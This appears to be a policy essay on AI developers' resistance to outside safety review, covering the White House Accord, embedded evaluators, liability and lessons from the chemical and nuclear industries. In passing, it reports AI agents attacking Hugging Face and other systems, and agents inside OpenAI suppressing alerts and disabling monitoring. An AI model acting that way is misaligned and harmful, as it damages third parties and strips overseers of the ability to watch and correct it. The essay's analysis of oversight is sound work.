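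We expect divisions of large companies to concede less to outside reviewers than independent labs do, because the parent has lawyers, press officers and other businesses that a bad report could embarrass. The head of a division may also lack the authority to sign an agreement alone. Google DeepMind published only its own summaries of testers' findings, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw a gap between the public messages of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's political conduct. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition of the institute's index published after SpaceX bought it. But Mistral, which has no parent, came last, and a large parent can pay for testing that a small company can't afford.

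Trade secrets are probably not the main reason companies resist outside review, though they would explain why Anthropic withheld its model architecture from METR and redacted so much of METR's November report. If secrecy were the main reason, companies that give their models away should welcome evaluators. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral all release models that anyone can download, and DeepSeek also publishes checkpoints from the middle of training, yet none of them disclosed any outside testing before release. They may reason that outsiders can test a model once it is public, but by then the release can't be undone.

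### Investors, staff shares and the race

Investors who hope to sell their shares on the stock market want regular releases and no unpleasant surprises. An evaluator's warning could lower the share price, and the company might have to disclose the warning to buyers. If this reasoning is right, companies will become more guarded as a listing approaches. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes a 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The employees were well placed to judge the motive, but their letter doesn't show that listing plans in particular made companies resist oversight.

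Contrary to what this explanation predicts, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings five weeks before its shares began trading, perhaps because it thought outside review would reassure investors. DeepSeek doesn't fit the explanation either. It grew out of a hedge fund that its founder also runs and had little need for outside investors, but it still wasn't open to evaluators.

Employees who own shares lose money if a finding delays a release, and may fear losing their shares if they complain. They are therefore likely to be quietest at the companies with the most valuable shares. Under OpenAI's earlier exit terms, former employees could lose their equity if they criticised the company, and the dispute over those terms led up to the 2024 letter.

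Yet some of the most outspoken critics have come from the richest companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. David Robinson, a key figure on OpenAI's safety systems team, quit the same month and published a scathing article about the company. Shares could still be keeping other employees quiet, since we never hear from the people who stay silent. Coxon and Robinson also spoke out as they left, when their companies had less power over them.

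Companies also resist outside review because it takes time, and a competitor that skips it gains a lead. The same pressure would also lead them to weaken their promises when rivals don't match them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, and the Future of Life Institute adds that some of the new versions depend on what competitors do.

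That is good evidence that competition weakens promises to stop work, but letting an evaluator watch puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than stopping does. Anthropic let METR in before any rival had made a similar arrangement. If competition were the only reason companies resist review, they should also welcome laws that slow everyone down equally, yet OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, which would bind its American rivals too.

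### What California's suit does to the incentives

Lawyers have reason to dislike outside review because a written finding can become evidence. California's case against OpenAI shows how this might happen. On 16 November 2026, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company under public nuisance and unfair competition laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. No court has yet tested the allegations.

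Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models were harder to supervise. Because published findings can be used this way, a cautious lawyer at another developer might well advise its researchers to write less down.

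But Bonta also faults OpenAI for secrecy, alleging that its "lack of transparency" keeps anyone from knowing the full extent of its violations. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's defence relies partly on outside review. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the independent report that the company had commissioned and published, and said the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major lab had identified.

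The fines are unlikely to matter much. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation. Counting each of the 80 alleged incidents once would bring the total to $200,000, though it could be far higher if a court counted the people who read a misleading statement. The other remedies are a greater threat to OpenAI. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its monitoring and test environments and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He has also sued the OpenAI Foundation, so a body with formal power over safety can become a defendant when things go wrong.

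Liability can make a company more or less willing to accept outside review, depending on whether it expects to have time to fix what the evaluator finds. Suppose a hidden flaw has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost the developer $500 million, an expected cost of $50 million. If an evaluator finds the flaw and the company fixes it for $20 million, the company is $30 million better off. If the company reads the report and leaves the flaw in place, a court might double the damages because the company knew about it, which would raise the expected cost to $100 million.

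Liability for flaws that a company has already fixed can give it a reason to avoid review. If plaintiffs could use the evaluator's report in other cases, at an expected cost to the company of $40 million, the total cost of finding and fixing the flaw would rise from $20 million to $60 million. The company would then do better by not looking for the flaw.

Developers have less reason to avoid written findings if they must pay for accidents whether or not they were careless, because what they knew then matters less. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The act would have this effect if courts read it as imposing liability without fault.

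OpenAI's behavior suggests that legal exposure isn't the main reason companies resist outside review. After Bonta served his subpoena in September, OpenAI didn't pull back, and it announced four embedded evaluators on the day he sued. It had been preparing the contracts since at least early October, so the suit can't have prompted them. Still, OpenAI kept the right to redact confidential evidence and to choose which staff Apollo Research could question, as a company worried about lawsuits would.

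### Why nine companies can't settle it

No explanation fits every case, and nine companies are too few to measure how much each explanation matters. A statistical model with a baseline and an effect for each of the seven causes would have eight unknowns and only nine grades to fit. Even if someone had assigned the causes to the companies at random, the model would appear to explain, on average, about 88% of the variation in the grades.

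The causes also occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. xAI has a dominant founder, a rich parent company and fierce rivals. The Chinese companies differ from the American ones in their owners, regulators and legal systems. Adding more companies to the comparison wouldn't help much, because most of those outside the frontier have less to hide and attract few evaluators.

In June 2026 METR still needed OpenAI's permission to publish, but by mid-November both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let evaluators work inside the companies. Their founders, training secrets and staff shareholdings had not changed enough in those five months to explain this, but their models had broken into other organisations' systems and the public had found out. The companies may have agreed because of public pressure, legal danger, real alarm among managers or something else. Still, the shift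 suggests that resistance to outside review depends at least as much on a company's circumstances as on its structure.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also mentions an allegation that confidential material went to an outside safety organisation.

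The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

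Balesni also worked on the investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied ever sharing any.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduces. They said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described, and they denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

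OpenAI invited METR in, and Korbak's work included dealing with METR. We don't know what information the company thinks the three mishandled or who received it, because it didn't say in either of its statements. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against a critic.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. They were largely wrong, since six weeks later OpenAI announced METR as one of four evaluators, though with less access than METR had proposed.

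The researchers' other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to talk to outsiders, is harder to check. But it seems more plausible, because employees can't easily avoid a mistake their employer won't describe. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, but the public reply came from research managers. The committee could have examined the evidence in private and then told staff whether contact with METR had been the problem.

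### Objections with merit

Even a company with nothing to hide might have good reasons to resist outside review. One way to test an objection is to offer a remedy for the stated problem and see whether the objection goes away. A company that fears leaks should be willing to admit evaluators who read files only on its machines and agree to a cooling-off period. If it still refuses, it may be more worried about embarrassment.

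Qualified evaluators are in short supply. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly for lack of capacity and partly because it was busy with a longer project at OpenAI. A developer can reasonably refuse to delay a release for months to wait for a qualified team. Citing the shortage is less reasonable when the developer gave evaluators only a few days' notice, because it controls how much notice it gives.

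Developers also reasonably object that outside evaluators may be captured, meaning that they come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, and OpenAI offers to pay its outside testers. But this seems a weak reason for a company to check itself instead, since its own employees depend on it even more.

The most serious objection is that a few small, unelected organisations could end up deciding, in practice, what counts as safe. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has urged caution about this. Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia until November, believes the companies themselves bear the responsibility. Relying on so few testers could also leave developers with the same blind spots. Apollo Research tested flagship models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the first half of 2026, and SecureBio and Irregular each worked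 for two of the three. If Apollo Research misses something, all three developers may miss it too.

Huang's view is compatible with outside review, since a listed company remains responsible for its accounts even though an auditor examines them. Nadella's concern would matter more if evaluators could block releases, but at present they can only publish their findings, usually with parts missing. His concern is also an argument for more evaluators, and for giving final decisions to a government that voters can remove. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside developers, while the two rival bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models.

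### What can lower resistance

Companies gain less from keeping evaluators out when whistleblowers are protected, because management can't rely on a problem staying hidden. California and Illinois already protect certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the state's AI law. But an employee who takes the same concern to staff at METR, an outside evaluator, may not be covered, because METR isn't an authority.

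A company's own policy can protect staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and Google ten out of ten for this protection, and gave OpenAI and Meta zero. Four months later, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. No company got any credit for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation, or for having an outsider certify that its reporting system works.

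Even a good written policy may not match what a company does. Meta got full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. A founder who wants staff to speak freely should leave such clauses out of severance agreements, as Anthropic said in 2024 that it would.

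Share terms matter at least as much as severance. Suppose an engineer holds $3 million of vested shares, which already belong to her, and expects another $1 million to vest over the next year. If the company can take back vested shares from its critics, speaking out puts all $4 million at risk. If it can't, she risks only the $1 million she would lose if she were dismissed. The company could protect even this by holding the unvested shares until an outside arbitrator has ruled on the dismissal. If it was worried about leaks, it could still cut off her access to its systems immediately.

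Narrow confidentiality categories help staff as well as evaluators. If the lab writes down which subjects employees can discuss with its evaluators and which need permission, careful employees will know what they can say, and the company can prove that someone broke the rules. The safety committee should also review the dismissal of anyone who has worked with evaluators in the past year. It could then confirm publicly, without revealing secrets, whether that work was the reason for the dismissal.

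Safe harbour rules address the fear of legal consequences by protecting people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. American aviation has had such a rule since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reports it within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty, but crimes and accidents don't qualify.

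An AI version could stop plaintiffs from using an evaluator's finding as evidence of carelessness if the company reported the flaw promptly and fixed it by a deadline. In the earlier example, this would remove the extra $40 million that made it cheaper not to look for flaws. The rule should not cover harm that the flaw had already caused, or a company that read the report and ignored it. Only lawmakers can grant this protection, but a new lab can offer a smaller one itself by promising not to sue evaluators who follow the agreed rules in good faith.

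### Questions to ask before negotiating

Evaluators and developers may have to negotiate in a hurry this month. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An evaluator, or someone whom a company has invited onto a safety body, can learn a lot about likely resistance by asking for written answers to a few questions first:

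- Who can turn down a request for access, and who can overrule that person? If a parent company or major investor has to agree, someone from there should join the talks.
- When did an outside finding last delay a release or change a safeguard? A company that welcomes review should be able to show the finding and what it did next.
- Which parts of an evaluator's earlier report would the company remove today, and why? Marking up a real document reveals more than discussing confidentiality in general.
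- Do the lawyers ask for findings by telephone, or see them before the safety team does? Either habit suggests that legal exposure is driving decisions.
- Does the company expect a share sale, a listing or a major release in the next year? If so, the two sides should agree now on what happens if a bad finding arrives the week before.
- What would make the company accept wider access? If it wants its rivals to go first, it should name them and commit to following within a fixed time.
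- What can an engineer tell an evaluator without asking a manager, and what happens to her job and shares if the company later decides that she said too much?

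## Whether early adopters set a norm for later entrants

Outside review puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its rivals submit to it too, so a founder deciding how much review to accept will want to know whether early adopters have influenced other companies. A practice becomes a norm when companies follow it partly because others do and expect it of them. But a practice can also spread because several companies respond to the same accident, law or customers, without paying much attention to each other.

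### What would show a norm

Good evidence that early adopters set a norm would show that later companies adopted the practice in substance as well as name, kept to it when it put them at a disadvantage, and would not have adopted it without the earlier example.

The last part is the hardest to establish, as an earlier set of White House pledges shows. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments, which included better testing and sharing information about harms. A year later, MIT Technology Review asked the companies what they had done (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, 2024). They reported more red-teaming, in which people probe a model for flaws, and more watermarks on AI-generated content. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed their answers, said it wasn't clear whether they would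 have taken these steps without the pledges. Red-teaming also helps a company find faults before its customers do, so it probably would have grown somewhat anyway.

### How practices spread

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, studied how standards such as votes for women and the ban on landmines spread between states. They describe a three-stage life cycle. First, campaigners they call norm entrepreneurs persuade a few states to adopt a standard. Once enough states have joined to reach a tipping point, others follow in a cascade because they want to be seen as respectable members of the group, often without much pressure at home. In the last stage, people stop arguing about the standard because law, professional training and habit keep it in place.

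Finnemore and Sikkink found that the tipping point rarely came before about a third of states had adopted a standard. For example, about 60 states supported the landmine ban in May 1997, and around 120 signed the treaty that December. A third of six AI companies is only two, and we can't infer from research on nearly 200 states whether two companies are enough. Finnemore and Sikkink also thought that adoption by some states mattered much more to a standard's success than adoption by others.

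Finnemore and Sikkink's most useful idea here is that researchers can detect a norm before everyone obeys it, because governments that break an accepted standard tend to make excuses. The United States explained why it needed landmines in Korea, and Finnemore and Sikkink took this as a sign that it recognised the new standard against landmines.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become alike, even without evidence that this makes them work better. Governments or other organisations they depend on can coerce them. Managers who don't know what works copy an organisation that looks successful. People with the same professional training and contacts carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

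These causes should produce different patterns of adoption. A coerced company will do what the government or its powerful partner requires and little more. An imitator may copy the visible parts of a practice and miss the parts that make it work. If professional ties matter most, the companies that hire from the same small circle should adopt first.

### Six firms and a shock

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how two nearly identical crowds can behave very differently. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and so on until everyone has joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter.

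The same model works for companies deciding whether to accept outside review. Suppose each of six firms has a threshold and joins once that many other firms are taking part.

| Case | Thresholds | Firms taking part after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| No firm with threshold 1 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, then no change |
| The second case after a shared shock | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |

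In the second case, no firm follows the leader, because every other firm waits until at least two have adopted. Then an accident frightens them all and lowers each positive threshold by one. Two firms now follow the leader, bringing the total to three. The firms whose thresholds are now 2 and 3 then join, and the last firm follows them.

All six firms eventually take part in both the first and the third case, so counting adopters doesn't show whether they joined through imitation alone or needed a shock. The speed of adoption doesn't show this either, because the bursts of adoption after the shock would be the same if the firms had started with thresholds of 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

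The leader still matters after this shock because the lowest remaining threshold is 1, so no other company would have adopted without it. But if a shock lowered every threshold to zero, all six would adopt at once and the leader's example would have no effect. To tell which happened, we need evidence about motives, or a company that went through the same shock and didn't adopt.

### Safety frameworks

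Safety frameworks have probably spread further than any other voluntary safety practice in AI. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and promoted it to other companies, much like what Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm entrepreneur. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By the end of 2025 about a dozen companies had done so, and California law now requires large developers to have one.

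OpenAI and Google had a reason besides Anthropic's example to write down their safety policies. Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish theirs. But both OpenAI and Google chose Anthropic's basic design, which ties stronger safeguards to stated levels of capability. The request didn't require that design, so it seems likely that they imitated Anthropic or shared advisers with it.

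The frameworks differ a lot in substance. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments but had no framework by the summit. Many of the published frameworks were vague.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defended this vagueness. It compared early frameworks to a start-up's first basic product, which the company releases, learns from and improves. Google DeepMind called its own framework exploratory. Karnofsky argued that waiting for risk management as rigorous as the nuclear industry's could take decades, so critics should look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the open questions they list. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic the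 following year, has a good point about first drafts, but companies can also weaken a framework by revising it, so counting revisions isn't enough to show improvement.

The weakening began in earnest in 2025. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", but didn't specify what they would be more protective than.

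Anthropic went further in February 2026 by weakening its 2023 promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic's original pledge had a threshold of zero, because the company promised to stop regardless of what others did. Both companies have now made their caution depend partly on their rivals, so one company's retreat can spread. Suppose all six firms in the example have joined, and their thresholds then return to 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as memories of the accident fade. No firm leaves, because each sees five others taking part. But if the firm with threshold 3 drops out for its own reasons, the firm with threshold 5 sees only four others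 and leaves. The firm with threshold 4 then sees only three others and leaves too, so one firm's decision has reduced the number taking part from six to three.

OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, especially the promise to announce any change, because a company that has to explain a change publicly may decide against making it. Anthropic's revision is also easy to defend as honest, since a company might not keep a promise to stop while its competitors continue. Still, the most demanding part of the original framework is gone, and the practice of publishing a framework has spread most successfully.

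OpenAI's expensive pauses in 2026 are only weak evidence that early adopters set a norm. The company paused after its agents attacked another company, which would have been a strong reason to pause even if no other developer had ever promised to.

The new state laws fit Finnemore and Sikkink's last stage, in which a practice no longer depends on persuasion. The laws do much more to preserve the practice of having a framework than to preserve its content, since each developer writes its own. A late entrant that becomes a large developer will therefore have a framework whatever it thinks of Anthropic's, but the law doesn't require it to promise a pause.

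### Testing before release

Outside testing before release has followed a similar path. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The second group signed 21 months after the first, just as the Trump administration was becoming more worried about powerful models, so they seem to have been responding more to the government than to their two rivals' example.

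By July 2026, outside testing before release had largely become standard practice, according to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), though its future had been very uncertain two years earlier. Apollo Research does such testing for a living, and its claim is true mainly of the biggest American companies. Five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had disclosed no such testing.

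Even where companies allow outside testing, it is often limited. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release, and he expected this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He thinks only a legal requirement would change that. A later company can therefore follow the practice by giving an evaluator a week with a finished model, and many readers of its release notes won't notice the difference from more thorough testing.

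### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Embedded evaluation is a better test of whether leaders influence followers, because the main steps are recent and public.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 12–13 September | Dario Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators; the heads of four other companies respond |
| 18 September | Anthropic names Accenture; more than 100 researchers and practitioners publish minimum conditions |
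| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-level access for METR |
| 13–16 November | OpenAI and its evaluators announce narrower pilots |
| Early December | The Accord's signatories agree on target dates |

The first responses to Amodei's announcement came quickly. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the researchers' letter, links to posts on X by Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and treats all five as calls for embedding outside organisations. According to the posting times encoded in X's post numbers, Musk responded about an hour after Amodei, Altman after two and a half hours, Hassabis after nine and Nadella after about 30. Four executives wouldn't have chosen the same 30 hours independently, so Amodei's announcement must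 have triggered the other posts, but the timing doesn't show that it changed what any of the four was willing to do.

The letter's signatories tried to define what the oversight should involve before companies could adopt it in name only. Besides the rules on independence, they asked each company to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let these organisations report disagreements with each other or with the company's staff. They also wanted evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board and one to one with its staff, to keep their funding when their conclusions are unflattering, and to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

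The White House Accord, signed 11 days later, asks for much less. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with President Trump. The two-page text commits their companies to four layers of control:

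- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
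- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Under the third layer, the outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The Accord also creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

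Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't say who counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could assess controls it had helped design, and two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them. She is still right that the Accord omits these rules, and the September letter had already shown one way to supply them.

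OpenAI had made a strong promise, Altman's pledge of "employee-like access", and a weaker one, the Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that when the company announced its November agreements, it cited the Accord and didn't mention the pledge. One of the pilots will last only six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Boise State Public Radio reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, told his followers that the pledge was "just an awkward overpromise". Korbak has his own dispute with the company, but the published terms support his view of the access pledge.

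Finnemore and Sikkink might find this more encouraging than Korbak does. OpenAI made excuses for falling short of employee-like access and promised to go further later, rather than claiming that such access was unnecessary. Organisations talk this way when they accept that people expect more of them. But the Accord gave OpenAI a lower standard that it could truthfully claim to meet. A weak agreement among many companies can therefore undermine a strong promise by one of them, even when everyone who signs it means well.

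Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft are not known to have announced embedded evaluators of their own by early December. Google and Meta do have some experience with outside evaluation, having let METR study internal models for its Frontier Risk Report earlier in the year. Zuckerberg welcomed the Accord as a "significant positive step". Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab didn't sign it. The last two, both young labs, are not known to have an embedded evaluator.

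The Accord's form of outside review should spread further than embedding. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. If they meet the December deadline, all six will have an outside auditor within four months of signing, while two have let evaluators work inside the company. This would fit DiMaggio and Powell's concept of coercive pressure even though the Accord isn't binding, because every signatory has reasons to stay on good terms with the White House.

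### Imitation or the same accident?

OpenAI may have embedded evaluators because Anthropic did, or because both companies' models had broken into other people's systems that summer. ITPro writes that political pressure forced OpenAI to do it and that OpenAI admits this, but it quotes only OpenAI's sentence citing the Accord, which is not an admission. The subpoena from California and the Accord did put some pressure on OpenAI, so Mowshowitz also goes too far in saying that nobody was forcing it.

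Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own in August but did not embed evaluators, which suggests that something besides the accidents influenced OpenAI's decision. This is weak evidence, because Meta's incident may have been less serious or less embarrassing. Altman made his promise in reply to Amodei, which points to Anthropic's example as an influence. Professional ties probably helped too, since METR and Apollo Research had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic for years and neither company had to find an evaluator it trusted.

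The third row of the table therefore seems to match autumn 2026 best. Anthropic acted first, but its example would probably have had less effect in a quiet year. Anthropic was already moving in this direction before the accidents. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and had tested its internal monitoring. On 5 July 2026, about a week before the attack on Hugging Face, Apollo Research called for outsiders to examine whole training runs.

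Later companies may also follow earlier ones because the earlier ones have made outside oversight easier. Apollo Research argued in July that outside examination of training runs only works if it becomes the norm, because evaluators need to spread the cost of developing their methods over several developers. Evaluators can't build expertise without access, and developers hesitate to give access to people without expertise. Each pilot reduces this problem for the next company. Apollo also said the work can run alongside training, which avoids one of the main objections to testing a finished model, that it can delay release. A new lab in 2028 might therefore embed evaluators more readily than one in 2026, even if it doesn't care about its reputation.

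None of these companies has yet had to give up much to stick with embedded evaluation. The first test will come when an evaluator finds something serious shortly before a major release. Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in development decisions.

### The trust that nobody copied

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have influenced other companies, because an account of its design appeared in 2023, before Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab were founded and before OpenAI reorganised. None of the three is publicly known to have given special voting shares to outsiders with no stake in the company. OpenAI's Foundation can appoint directors, but its power comes from the non-profit that has existed since 2015, so it isn't a copy of the Trust.

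Anthropic's legal label, "public benefit corporation", spread much more widely. Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI's business both adopted it. When OpenAI announced its plan in May 2025, it called this the standard form for companies like itself and named Anthropic and xAI as examples. This is unusually direct evidence of imitation, or at least of using rivals to justify a decision. But xAI had given up the status a year earlier, which most people hadn't noticed, so OpenAI may not have checked closely what it was copying.

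This is largely because the founders of a public benefit corporation can keep all their votes, whereas a trust that elects directors permanently takes votes from founders or investors. Anthropic's first trustees also had no visible success that might have persuaded others to accept that loss, and by the time Anthropic listed on the stock market, it had given its founders a majority of the ordinary votes. Investors can truthfully object that no competitor has a trust, so a founder will have to want one for its own sake.

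### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries also promised to regulate themselves after a disaster, with different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in the late 1980s. Members had to accept principles and codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. For its first decade the American programme did not require outside verification, and the association does not seem to have expelled any member for breaking the codes.

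In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic releases of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and members cleaned up more slowly than non-members after the programme started. King and Lenox concluded that membership without penalties attracts companies that want the reputation without the effort.

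Joining wasn't random, so members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this and still found that participation raised pollution by about 16%. Yet in a companion study, they found that participating plants had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

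If the same is true of AI, the Accord may work better than its critics expect against models that escape and attack other companies, because such attacks are public and humiliate the developer. It would work less well against harms that fall on outsiders and are hard to trace, such as a model that makes fraud slightly easier everywhere.

America's nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains that they knew another serious accident anywhere could end the industry. INPO inspects every plant with teams that include experienced staff from other operators. It grades the plants and reveals the grades to the operators' chief executives at a private meeting, where the chief executive of a badly run plant has to sit among peers who know its grade.

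The industry's insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both reinforced peer pressure. The insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, and the Commission could close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect when the Commission shut it in 1987, after finding that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh report to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees considers INPO a success, but he doesn't claim that it could have succeeded without the regulator.

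Nearly all the companies that mattered to each programme had joined it, so an observer in 1990 could have learned very little from membership counts about which programme was working. The programmes differed in whether anyone checked on members and in what a company lost by doing badly.

The Accord requires someone to check compliance, which early Responsible Care did not, but it has no grades that rivals can see and no penalty for a poor result. INPO's method would also be harder to use in AI than in nuclear power. American electricity companies in 1979 were mostly local monopolies that lost nothing by showing each other their mistakes, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff. An outside body that inspected all the AI companies and reported only grades to their boards might solve this problem, since no company would see another's secrets.

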